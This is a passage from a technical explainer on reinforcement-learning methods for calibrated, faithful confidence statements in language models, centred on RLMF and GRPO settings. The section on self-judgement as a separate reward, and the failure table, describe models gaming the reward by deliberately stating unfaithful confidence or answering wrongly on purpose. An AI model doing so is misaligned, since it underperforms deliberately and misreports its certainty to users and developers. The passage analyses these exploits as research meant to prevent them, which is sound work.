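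Zhao's team trained the same base model on the same problems and ended with a gain, so the decline probably depends on settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also examines whether rewarding average self-certainty brings lasting gains. It proposes comparing responses at several ranked levels of certainty and using the outcome as a yes-or-no reward.

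All of these methods increase the model's confidence. That improves calibration if the model was underconfident, or if its accuracy rises faster than its confidence. But none of them rewards a model for detecting its own uncertainty.

### RLMF step by step

Liu and colleagues start from the idea that a model that can judge its own performance is better placed to improve it. RLMF could in principle work with any task that has a numerical score. They use it for faithful calibration. One training step works like this:

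1. The model writes 32 completions for a question, with a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence.
2. A judge model estimates the intrinsic confidence of each sentence by checking it against the group's other completions, so the same samples serve for both training and measurement.
3. Software calculates five rewards for each completion and adds them up with different weights.
4. It also finds the actual share of faithful sentences, meaning those whose stated confidence is less than 0.10 from the intrinsic confidence.
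5. In a separate prompt, the model sees the question and its own completion, and gives a number from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that the stated confidence matches its true confidence. This is its predicted faithfulness.
6. The accuracy of that prediction is Z = 1 − (predicted − actual)².
7. If the completion's faithfulness reward is above the group's average, the software multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z.

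In the five rewards below, c is the stated confidence in a sentence, g is the intrinsic confidence, and a is 1 if the completion is correct and 0 if not.

| Reward | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 minus the average of (c − g)² over the sentences | 12 |
| Factual calibration | 1 − (average c − a)² | 1 |
| Correctness | a | 1 |
| Strict format | 1 if the format is perfect, otherwise −1 | 3 |
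| Partial format | 0 if the format is perfect, down to −1 for many errors | 3 |

Suppose a correct completion has two sentences, with stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and intrinsic confidences of 0.85 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.3, so the faithfulness reward is 1 − (0.0025 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.954. The average stated confidence is 0.75, which gives a factual calibration reward of 0.9375. With perfect formatting, the total is 12 × 0.954 + 0.9375 + 1 + 3 = 16.4. Only the first sentence has a gap within 0.10, so the actual share of faithful sentences is 0.5. If the model predicted a share of 0.9, then Z = 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.

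The factual calibration and correctness rewards together equal RLCR's reward plus 1, with the average stated confidence in place of a single number. RLMF in this form therefore still needs correct answers, though they count for much less than faithfulness. For a one-sentence answer with intrinsic confidence g and probability p of being right, stating a confidence of (12g + p) / 13 earns the most from these rewards. If the model always repeats an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, its intrinsic confidence is 100% and the factual reward lowers the best stated confidence only to 97%. Scaling by 1 + Z gives faithfulness even more influence.

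RLMF splits the advantage into two parts. Let f be the weighted faithfulness reward, o the sum of the other weighted rewards, and f̄ and ō their group averages:

- If f is above f̄: advantage = (o − ō) + (f − f̄) × (1 + Z)
- Otherwise: advantage = (o − ō) + (f − f̄)

The model is asked how confident it is that its numbers match, but the software compares its reply with the share of sentences within 0.10, a threshold missing from the prompt. The model could therefore give a sensible reply and still get a low Z. The update also does not act on the prediction's tokens, because the prediction is not part of the completion. RLMF reinforces answers whose faithfulness the model happened to predict well, and the predictions themselves can improve only indirectly, through the parameters that both tasks share.

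### A group of three

Suppose a group has three completions, A, B and C, with faithfulness rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and each has the same total for its other rewards. The average faithfulness reward is 0.85. If the faithfulness reward has a weight of 12, A's total reward is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 above the group average.

| Completion | Faithfulness reward | Weighted deviation | Z | Advantage under RLMF |
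|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | +1.2 | 0.99 | 1.2 × 1.99 = +2.39 |
| B | 0.90 | +0.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 × 1.75 = +1.05 |
| C | 0.70 | −1.8 | not used | −1.8 |

Standard reinforcement learning would use the weighted deviations unchanged. RLMF nearly doubles A's and raises B's by 75%. Most of that increase would occur regardless of how accurate the self-judgement was. A's Z of 0.99 means its prediction was wrong by 0.1, and B's Z of 0.75 means its prediction was wrong by 0.5, yet their multipliers differ by only 14%.

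The difference can still change the order of two similar completions. With deviations of 1.2 and 1.1, the second would rank above the first if the model had judged it more accurately, because 1.1 × 1.99 = 2.19 and 1.2 × 1.75 = 2.10.

If each completion has one sentence, the gaps between stated and intrinsic confidence are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.55. None is below 0.10, so the actual share of faithful sentences is 0 in all three. A's Z of 0.99 then means that the model predicted a share of 0.1. A receives the largest boost partly because the model correctly judged that its stated confidence was off. A can receive this boost without any faithful sentences because the faithfulness reward compares completions with the group average, while the share of faithful sentences depends on a fixed threshold.

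### What the experiment found

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first had a supervised warm-up, then trained on 2,000 PopQA questions that the researchers selected using the model's ratings of its own responses. They tested them on ten datasets, including PopQA, school science, competition mathematics and unanswerable questions. "Standard RL" in the table means the same training without the scaling by 1 + Z. Faithfulness is cMFG*, and the Brier score again uses intrinsic confidence. All figures are averages over the ten datasets.

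| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Standard RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Standard RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.54 | 57% | 0.43 |
| | Standard RL | 0.76 | 41% | 0.19 |
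| | RLMF | 0.83 | 56% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 0.52 | 49% | 0.46 |
| | Standard RL | 0.75 | 37% | 0.28 |
| | RLMF | 0.82 | 50% | 0.22 |

RLMF gave the highest faithfulness score for every model, and its scores were similar on all ten datasets. It also maintained the accuracy of the two smaller models, whereas standard RL reduced it by 12 to 16 percentage points. Training Llama or Qwen3-8B on any of three other datasets instead of PopQA still gave faithfulness scores of 0.80 or 0.81, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell to between 41% and 47%.

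The improvement of "up to 63%" over standard RL reported in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.51 for faithfulness with standard RL and 0.83 with RLMF. The 0.51 is an unusually poor baseline, because standard RL left the model less faithful than it had been before any training. The warm-up had already lowered its faithfulness on several datasets, for example from 0.59 to 0.35 on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Standard RL then reached 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on HaluEval, a test of detecting false statements, and 0.32 on ARC-Challenge. When Liu and colleagues selected the training questions using 20 self-ratings per question instead of one, standard RL scored 0.62. For the other three models, RLMF scored about 9% higher than standard RL, for example 0.84 compared with 0.77 for Llama.

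Another comparison in the paper shows no advantage from RLMF for Llama. On randomly chosen PopQA questions and without the warm-up, it scored 0.78 with both standard RL and RLMF. The benefit for Qwen3-8B is clearer. Without the warm-up, but with selected questions, the model scored 0.48 with standard RL and about 0.69 with RLMF.

The Brier scores are also mixed. RLMF gave worse scores than standard RL for Llama (0.26 against 0.20) and Qwen3-4B (0.28 against 0.19), and better scores for the other two models. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's average accuracy would score about 0.24 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen3-4B. So after RLMF, agreement among these two models' repeated answers predicted correctness slightly worse than this constant confidence.

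The paper also compares the trained models with three commercial models, GPT-5 (2025), Gemini 3 Flash (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), which scored between 0.61 and 0.70. These models are no longer recent, and the results may not apply to their successors. The comparison is also between models trained for this task and models that were only prompted, and between stated numbers and wording that a judge has to rate. The commercial models were far more accurate, at 69% to 78%.

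Liu and colleagues argue that RLMF works on instruction-tuned models, where direct confidence rewards had little effect, and that it avoids the reversals described in *No Free Lunch*. The first claim is fair, since all their models were instruction-tuned. The second is harder to assess because they tested each model every 100 steps and reported the version that was most faithful on PopQA, so the main results would not show a later decline. Their reward also includes correctness, so unlike Intuitor's, it encourages the model to keep its answers accurate.

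### Changing the formula

Liu and colleagues tried many other versions of RLMF on Llama. In the first group of variants below, k replaces the 1 in 1 + Z. The next two change which part of the advantage the multiplier applies to, and the rest change how Z is calculated.

| Version | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
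| k = 0 | 0.69 | 17% | 0.22 |
| k = 2 | 0.76 | 22% | 0.41 |
| k = 4 | 0.71 | 21% | 0.52 |
| Scale the whole advantage | 0.71 | 17% | 0.59 |
| Scale the faithfulness part of every completion | 0.69 | 19% | 0.55 |
| Z minus the group's average Z | 0.80 | 37% | 0.47 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation | 0.71 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Z = 1 − error | 0.77 | 38% | 0.27 |
| Z = 1 − error to the power ¾ | 0.62 | 38% | 0.36 |
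| Z = 1 − square root of error | 0.74 | 42% | 0.35 |

It makes sense to leave below-average completions unscaled, because scaling would make the penalty larger when the model judges itself accurately, which is the opposite of what RLMF is meant to encourage. For example, C in the group of three has a deviation of −1.8. Scaling would change this to −3.58 if the model had judged C well, with a Z of 0.99, but to −3.15 if it had judged C badly, with a Z of 0.75.

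The paper's reason for k = 1 is less convincing. It says that adding 1 prevents a faithful completion with a poor self-judgement from ranking below an unfaithful one. But on faithfulness alone, this can't happen even with k = 0, because multiplying a positive deviation by any Z from 0 to 1 can't make it negative. The added 1 instead ensures that RLMF never reinforces a faithful completion less than standard RL would.

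The poor result for k = 0 is surprising for the same reason. If the self-judgements were good, Z would be close to 1, so multiplying by Z would change almost nothing. Training should then have resembled standard RL, with a faithfulness score near 0.77 and an accuracy near 40%. Instead the model scored 0.69, and its accuracy fell from 31% before training to 17%. Either Z was often far below 1, which would mean the model judged itself badly, or results vary widely between runs.

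The last three rows also suggest that results vary between runs. For a prediction that is wrong by 0.5, the original formula gives a Z of 0.75, and the three alternatives give 0.50, 0.41 and 0.29. If harsher penalties were harmful, faithfulness should fall in that order, but the scores are 0.84, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.74. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed, searched over learning rates for each version, and reported the best result. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of the difference between 0.77 and 0.84 comes from RLMF.

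### Self-judgement as a separate reward

If Z were instead added to the total as a sixth reward, a model could earn points by being consistently unfaithful. It could always state a confidence far from its intrinsic confidence and predict a faithfulness of 0. Its predictions would then be perfect, and Z would always be 1.

Whether deliberately missing increases the reward depends on the weights. Suppose a model that tries its best gives one-sentence answers, gets within 0.10 of its intrinsic confidence 60% of the time, and has an average squared gap of 0.01. If it can't tell which answers fall within 0.10, its best prediction is always 0.6, which gives an average Z of 0.76. A second model deliberately misses by about 0.3, so its average squared gap is 0.10, and it always predicts 0.

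| Weights for faithfulness and Z | Honest model | Model that games the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 × 0.99 + 6 × 0.76 = 10.5 | 6 × 0.90 + 6 × 1 = 11.4 |
| 12 and 3 | 12 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.76 = 14.2 | 12 × 0.90 + 3 × 1 = 13.8 |

Gaming the reward increases it when the weights are equal and decreases it when they are 12 and 3, though a model with a poorer sense of its own faithfulness would gain more from gaming it.

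Liu and colleagues tried several weights on Llama, using randomly chosen questions. In one version, they counted Z only when the faithfulness reward exceeded a threshold, which blocks the exploit if the threshold is high enough.

| Use of Z | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling the advantage (RLMF) | 0.80 | 41% | 0.23 |
| Reward, with weights of 0 for faithfulness and 12 for Z | 0.71 | 21% | 0.25 |
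| Reward, with weights of 6 and 6 | 0.77 | 24% | 0.24 |
| Reward, with weights of 12 and 3 | 0.79 | 31% | 0.44 |
| The same, only if faithfulness is above 0.85 | 0.83 | 22% | 0.37 |

Training on self-judgement alone gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, about the same as the warm-up by itself (0.72). So rewarding good predictions without also rewarding faithfulness did not make the stated confidence more faithful. Adding the threshold gave a higher faithfulness score than RLMF but greatly reduced accuracy. RLMF's clear advantage is in accuracy, and its faithfulness score in this table may be slightly too high, because its results on the ten datasets average 0.78.

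The researchers also had the model write its prediction at the end of the completion, where training could act on it directly, but this also exposed the prediction to the exploit. Faithfulness was never higher than in the corresponding run with a separate prompt, and with weights of 0 and 12 it fell to 0.63. Liu and colleagues say that without a threshold, models tended to game the reward. They do not report how often this happened or what the predictions looked like.

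RLMF is less exposed to this exploit because Z counts only for completions with above-average faithfulness. It is still somewhat exposed, because in a group where every completion is unfaithful, the least unfaithful ones get a larger boost if the model predicts a low score. But that prediction is not part of the completion, so the update does not directly train the model to make it.

### Does a rising Z show better self-judgement?

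Liu and colleagues report that the average Z rose during training for both Llama and Qwen3-8B, and conclude that RLMF improves the model's ability to assess itself. But Z depends on both predicted and actual faithfulness. If the model always predicts a high score, Z will rise as its stated confidence becomes more faithful, even if its self-judgement doesn't improve.

Suppose a model gives one-sentence answers and always predicts 0.9. When the stated confidence is within 0.10 of the intrinsic confidence, Z is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. When it isn't, Z is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The table compares this model with one that always predicts the true share of faithful answers, which is the best constant prediction.

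| Share of answers that are faithful | Average Z, always predicting 0.9 | Average Z, always predicting the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The first model's average Z nearly doubles, although it gives the same prediction every time and can't tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one. Always predicting the best constant would also give an average Z of 0.83, so a high average doesn't show that a model can tell them apart.

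The real predictions may have varied little. When Liu and colleagues selected training questions by having models rate their own responses, they used a scale from 0 to 100 because ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 had clustered in a small range. RLMF uses a scale from 0 to 1 for its predictions. Its prompt includes an instruction to use the full range, but the paper does not show whether the model did.

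The paper plots only the average Z at each training step, so it cannot separate better self-judgement from better faithfulness. Separate curves for the average prediction and the actual share of faithful sentences would show which of them changed. They still would not show that the model can tell its faithful completions from its unfaithful ones, because that would require higher predictions for the faithful completions within the same stage of training.

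A constant prediction would also change the explanation of why RLMF works. If the model always predicts 0.9, the multiplier is 1.99 for a one-sentence answer within 0.10 of the intrinsic confidence and 1.19 for any other above-average answer. RLMF would then be a bonus for getting very close to the target, with no self-judgement involved. Such a bonus might well improve faithfulness, because the squared reward alone barely distinguishes between small errors. After weighting, a gap of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.03 points and a gap of 0.15 lowers it by 0.27.

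None of the published variants tests this. A direct test would be to train Llama with the prediction fixed at 0.9, and separately with a fixed multiplier for every above-average completion, using several random seeds for each. If either version also reached about 0.84, the model's self-judgements would not explain why RLMF is better than standard RL.

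## Setting up the training and recognising failure

Besides choosing a reward formula, developers have to decide how to ask for the confidence, whether to train on examples first, which questions to use, and how to turn rewards into updates. These decisions can matter as much as the reward. Liu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's faithfulness score from 0.63 to 0.78 by rewriting the prompt and removing one division from GRPO, about twice the 0.07 they later gained by adding self-judgement.

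### The prompt and the format

In RLMF, the model puts each sentence in one pair of tags and its confidence in that sentence in another, so software can read the numbers. Liu and colleagues tested six prompts with standard reinforcement learning before introducing a warm-up or selecting the questions. Llama scored 0.60 before training.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Faithfulness after training |
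|---|---|---|
| A | Confidence means how likely the sentence is to be correct | 0.63 |
| B | Confidence means internal certainty, whether or not the sentence is correct | 0.65 |
| C | As B, and the model has privileged access to its own confidence | 0.68 |
| D | As C, with five labelled bands, such as 0.71–0.90 for "high certainty" | 0.72 |
| E | As C, with six bands and longer descriptions | 0.66 |
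| F | As B, with the scoring rules for the reward | 0.65 |

The reward is for a different kind of confidence from the one requested in prompt A, so A's low score is unsurprising. It is less clear why C did better than B. Besides mentioning privileged access, C specifies two decimal places instead of one and includes an instruction to use the full range, and either change could have helped.

Showing the model the reward rules seems to have made no difference. Prompt F, which includes the rules, has the wording of B rather than D, and F and B both scored 0.65. Liu and colleagues conclude that the rules harmed performance, but they base this on a comparison with the best prompts. The rules shown also left out the reward for factual calibration. Nobody has tested adding the full rules to prompt D.

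The scale on which the model states its confidence also affects calibration, and a fine scale is useful only if the model uses more than a few points on it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, using several scales, and tested it on other subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.24 when the model chose between "low", "medium" and "high", 0.26 with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 0.33 with probabilities. Probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.64 for the three words. After a supervised warm-up, the ECE for probabilities in steps of 0.01 fell to 0.18, and they gave the best results of any scale on mathematics.

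### A supervised warm-up

Many developers first train the model to imitate examples in the right format. For RLMF, Liu and colleagues built these from the model's own responses:

1. Take 200 questions from each of the ten test datasets, and sample 21 responses to each.
2. Keep the first response and split it into sentences.
3. Use the other 20 to estimate the intrinsic confidence of each sentence.
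4. Add the tags and write in the estimates as the stated confidence.
5. Train on 1,800 of the resulting examples, and hold back 200 to choose the best version.

The table compares reinforcement learning with and without a warm-up in three studies. Faithfulness is better when higher and ECE when lower.

| Model, method and test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Calibration without | Calibration with |
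|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RLMF, ten datasets | 39% | 41% | faithfulness about 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLMF, ten datasets | 53% | 57% | faithfulness 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR, mathematics | 65.3% | 67.2% | ECE 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR, other subjects | 44.0% | 45.7% | ECE 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR, mathematics | 72.7% | 72.2% | ECE 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR, other subjects | 50.9% | 43.8% | ECE 0.25 | 0.18 |

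Calibration improved every time, but in the last row accuracy fell by seven percentage points, below the untrained base model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues used only 500 examples in that warm-up, with solutions from the base model and DeepSeek-R1's analyses of their weak points. They suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task damages abilities the model already had.

The RLMF warm-up also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 55% to 45%, but the reinforcement learning then made up the loss. Accuracy barely changed after Wang and colleagues' warm-up, in which the model imitated the reasoning only in correct responses. It went from 59.3% to 58.5% on mathematics and from 45.4% to 46.4% on other subjects. The three studies differ in too many ways to tell which feature prevented a similar drop. A developer can at least test accuracy on unrelated subjects after the warm-up,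 before paying for the reinforcement learning.

The RLMF warm-up also weakens one of Liu and colleagues' main claims, that their method generalises to ten datasets after training on PopQA alone. Only the reinforcement learning was limited to PopQA, because the warm-up had already shown the model confidence estimates for 200 questions from each of the ten datasets. The runs without a warm-up are a fairer test. Llama still does well in them, at about 0.80, but Qwen3-8B scores 0.69, well below its headline score of 0.83.

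### Choosing the questions

Liu and colleagues choose the training questions with a method they call metacognitive data selection. The model answers each PopQA question, hedging where it is unsure. It is then given its answer again and rates, from 0 to 100, how well the wording matches its internal confidence. The training set consists of the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

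They compared this with random selection and with a hardest-first method, which picks the questions where the model's measured faithfulness is lowest. All the runs below included the warm-up. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Questions | Llama, standard RL | Llama, RLMF | Qwen3-8B, RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Hardest first | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Highest ratings only | 0.75 | – | – |
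| Lowest ratings only | 0.75 | – | – |
| Half highest, half lowest | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The mixture did best in each column. But selecting questions does not help in every setting. Without a warm-up, Llama scored 0.78 with standard reinforcement learning on random questions and 0.75 on selected ones.

The paper gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy with random questions as 23% in the main comparison of selection methods but 53% in the full results in the appendix. The 23% is probably a mistake, because a separate appendix table on the warm-up also has 53% for what appears to be the same run. Accuracy with selected questions was 57%, so if 53% is correct, selection improved accuracy slightly and did not prevent a collapse.

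The ratings may help because they select a mixture of questions that the model answers consistently and questions that it doesn't, rather than because the model has self-knowledge. Training on only the highest-rated questions produced the version of Llama described earlier that was overconfident when unsure, and training on only the lowest-rated ones produced the version that was underconfident when sure. If the mixture is what matters, a developer could skip the ratings and choose questions by how much the model's repeated answers agree, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

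Training on more data does not always improve the score. With RLMF, Llama scored 0.80 after training on 1,000 selected questions, 0.84 after 2,000 and 0.80 after 4,000. A larger selection has to include less extreme ratings, which might explain the decline. These differences could also be due to chance, since each figure seems to come from a single random seed.

### Group size and computing cost

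RLMF also estimates intrinsic confidence from the group, so a small group makes that estimate worse as well. Liu and colleagues found that groups of 16 gave worse results and less stable estimates than groups of 32.

The noise also affects self-judgement. RLMF counts a sentence as faithful only if its stated confidence is within 0.10 of the estimate, so a faithful sentence often counts as unfaithful by chance. Suppose the model would support a sentence 60% of the time and contradict it otherwise, and it states a confidence of exactly 0.6. In a group of 32, the estimate from the other 31 completions falls within 0.10 of the stated value about 73% of the time. In a group of 16, this drops to 57%.

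Tightening the threshold makes this worse. At 0.05, the same sentence would pass 41% of the time even in a group of 32. When Liu and colleagues tried that threshold, Llama's faithfulness score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 and its accuracy from 41% to 28%.

Each RLMF run used six GPUs, four to update the model and two to generate completions and run the judge. To save memory, Liu and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and left the model's original ones fixed. With 32 completions per question and two sentences in each, comparing every sentence with the other 31 completions takes 32 × 2 × 31 = 1,984 verdicts per question. A method that scores confidence against an answer key doesn't need these comparisons. Each update used 64 completions, apparently from only two questions.

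### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can reverse the incentive for honest confidence. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Half the completions in a group give it a probability of 0.7 and half give it 0.9, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

| Advantage of stating 0.9 | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
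|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without the division, the large penalty for a confident mistake outweighs the more frequent small gains, so training favours the honest 0.7. The division makes the gain and the penalty the same size, so only their frequency matters, and training favours 0.9. Replacing the logarithm with a squared penalty gives exactly the same +0.4.

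Bereket and Leskovec derive the general formula. Let p be the true probability of the event. For a given prediction, let r₁ be the reward if the event happens and r₀ the reward if it doesn't, with group means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀. The expected advantage is then approximately:

p × (r₁ − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀) / σ₀

Without σ₁ and σ₀, this expression is the true advantage. Once predictions move above 50%, σ₀ exceeds σ₁. This difference pushes predictions higher, which widens the difference further.

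The test used an artificial task with 20 categories of question, each with its own probability of a "yes". The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With the division, it ended up stating 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

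Two other algorithms avoided this bias. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each completion's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. Neither divides by the standard deviation, and in the gene experiment both gave an ECE of about 0.04, as did GRPO without the division. Limiting the size of each update, which GRPO also does, did not bias the predictions.

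In question answering, the example applies most directly when every completion gives the same answer, because then either all of them are correct or all are wrong. If the answers differ, much of the variation in reward comes from correctness, and the effect on confidence is harder to predict. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias for a squared penalty but trained models only with the logarithmic reward.

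Removing the division raised Llama's faithfulness score from 0.72 to 0.78 in Liu and colleagues' tests, but probably for a different reason, since their main reward compares stated confidence with agreement and so does not depend on a chance outcome. The division also exaggerates small differences. If half the responses in a group state confidence that differs from their intrinsic confidence by 0.05, and the other half by 0.08, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as if the gaps had been 0 and 0.8. A difference of 0.03 may be only noise in the estimates.

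### Balancing the rewards

RLMF gives faithfulness a weight of 12 and each of its two format rewards a weight of 3. Liu and colleagues tested other weights on Llama with standard reinforcement learning. Arranged by the ratio of the faithfulness weight to each format weight, the results have a clear peak:

| Faithfulness weight | Each format weight | Ratio | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
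| 5 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 36% |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 25 | 3 | 8.3 | 0.57 | 32% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 0.49 | 32% |

Removing a format reward produced malformed responses, and software could read a confidence from few of them. Removing the correctness reward cut accuracy from 39% to 27%. The shape of the reward mattered less than its weight. A reward based on the squared gap between stated and intrinsic confidence gave 0.65, two versions based on cross-entropy gave 0.62 and 0.61, and the absolute gap gave 0.57.

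These tests still divided by the standard deviation, which cancels the overall scale of the rewards and leaves only their proportions. The final method omits this division, so the best weights may have changed.

Liu and colleagues also say that an unfaithful response can never earn more than a faithful one, but their formula allows it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question agree on something wrong and 40% agree on the right answer. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.6 is perfectly faithful and earns 15.64 points if its format is perfect. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.7 overstates its intrinsic confidence by 0.3, yet earns 15.83. Rewarding the right answer more may be sensible, but a developer should calculate such cases before relying on a set of weights.

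### Separating the signals for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives each completion one reward, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token. The tokens that state the confidence are therefore reinforced or discouraged partly according to whether the answer was correct. The table shows RLCR's reward for four completions, then the advantages the answer and the confidence would each get if they were rewarded separately.

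| Answer | Stated confidence | RLCR: every token | Separate: answer tokens | Separate: confidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | +0.78 | +0.5 | +0.28 |
| Right | 0.3 | +0.33 | +0.5 | −0.18 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.83 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.28 | −0.5 | +0.23 |

With a shared reward, this update reinforces doubt about a right answer and discourages doubt about a wrong one. These errors cancel out over many samples, because for any answer the better-calibrated confidence still gets a higher reward. Separate rewards should reach the same result with less noise. They also remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, as Rewarding Doubt does.

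Ma and colleagues, who derived the conflict between accuracy and calibration for overconfident models, designed DCPO to separate the two goals. Wang and colleagues compared it with RLCR, Rewarding Doubt, CoCA and C3RL. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics twice with each method, once from the original model and once from the model after their warm-up. The figures are ECE values.

| Method | Mathematics, original | Mathematics, warm-up | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, warm-up |
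|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

DCPO and RLCR are about equally well calibrated. Their accuracies are also within a percentage point, except on mathematics after the warm-up, where RLCR leads by 67.2% to 64.8%. Decoupling therefore brought little benefit here, and the warm-up mattered far more. Outside mathematics, the five methods ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without the warm-up and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. Average accuracy across the methods also rose with the warm-up, by 1.2 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 elsewhere. A developer with time for only one improvement should probably broaden the range of confidence the model starts with rather than look for a better algorithm.

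### Keeping the scores varied

Wang and colleagues use the term "confidence prior" for the scores a model tends to state before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does little to widen a narrow prior, and the resulting error can be large. If a model is right 30% of the time on some kind of question but never states less than 0.8, its average squared error is at least 0.25 higher than it needs to be.

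ECE can hide this, because a model can improve its ECE just by moving from one constant score to another. Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model used only a few different scores for each question.

The model had answered many questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, so 61% of the original warm-up targets were exactly 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the warm-up examples across confidence levels. With this warm-up before RLCR, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy across tests was 0.96 on mathematics and 0.73 on other subjects, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 without it.

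The prior may not be the only cause of the clustering. Wang and colleagues' formula for GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can also push confidence towards the extremes. A run without this division would show how much of the clustering remains, but they do not report one.

### Signs of failure

Total reward is a poor guide to whether training is going well, because a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. Plotting the correctness and calibration rewards separately helps, as does plotting the share of readable responses, the number of different scores per question, and accuracy on subjects outside the training. In Damani and colleagues' successful HotpotQA run, the correctness and calibration rewards both rose smoothly.

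Gibberish is the least understood of the failures below. Liu and colleagues often saw it after standard reinforcement learning, usually following a tag the model had not closed. Penalising long stretches of text after an unclosed tag did not help, nor did an extensive search over training settings. The researchers say RLMF made it rarer but give no counts, and their prompt for rewriting finished answers still includes an instruction to ignore gibberish.

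| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Tags are missing, or software can't read the confidence | The format rewards are too weak, the model has not learned the format, or the length limit cuts responses off | Use both strict and partial format rewards, add a warm-up, and check the length limit |
| Gibberish follows an unclosed tag | Unknown; common after standard reinforcement learning | Return to an earlier saved version, and add complete examples to the warm-up; do not rely on a penalty |
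| The model repeats one score, and ECE falls while AUROC stays flat | The model rarely stated other scores before training | Balance the warm-up across confidence levels, and include questions the model often gets wrong |
| Accuracy falls while more answers have a confidence near 0 | Deliberate errors earn more than honest attempts | Check the reward at low confidence, or keep the confidence penalty away from the answer tokens |
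| Accuracy falls only on subjects outside the training | The warm-up has damaged earlier abilities | Test after the warm-up, shorten it, and imitate reasoning only from correct responses |
| Scores move to the extremes, and reward on held-out questions falls | GRPO is dividing by the standard deviation | Remove the division, or use RLOO or PPO |

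## Turning confidence scores into natural language

After RLMF training, a model puts a confidence score after every sentence. Software can use these scores directly, for example to hide every sentence that scores below 0.5, but they make a paragraph tiresome for people to read. Eikema and colleagues note that research on communication suggests words are more natural and intuitive than numbers, though less precise.

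A developer could instead reward the model for choosing faithful hedges. In the RLMF paper, Liu and colleagues decided against this because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of what a model writes, and faithfulness scores do not penalise repetition. A model could start every sentence it is 60% confident in with "It is likely that" without lowering its score. They report no experiment with such a reward, but a model trained on a fixed list of hedges became repetitive in their tests. They therefore train the model to state its confidence as a number and have a second model turn the numbers into words.

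### From a score to a hedge

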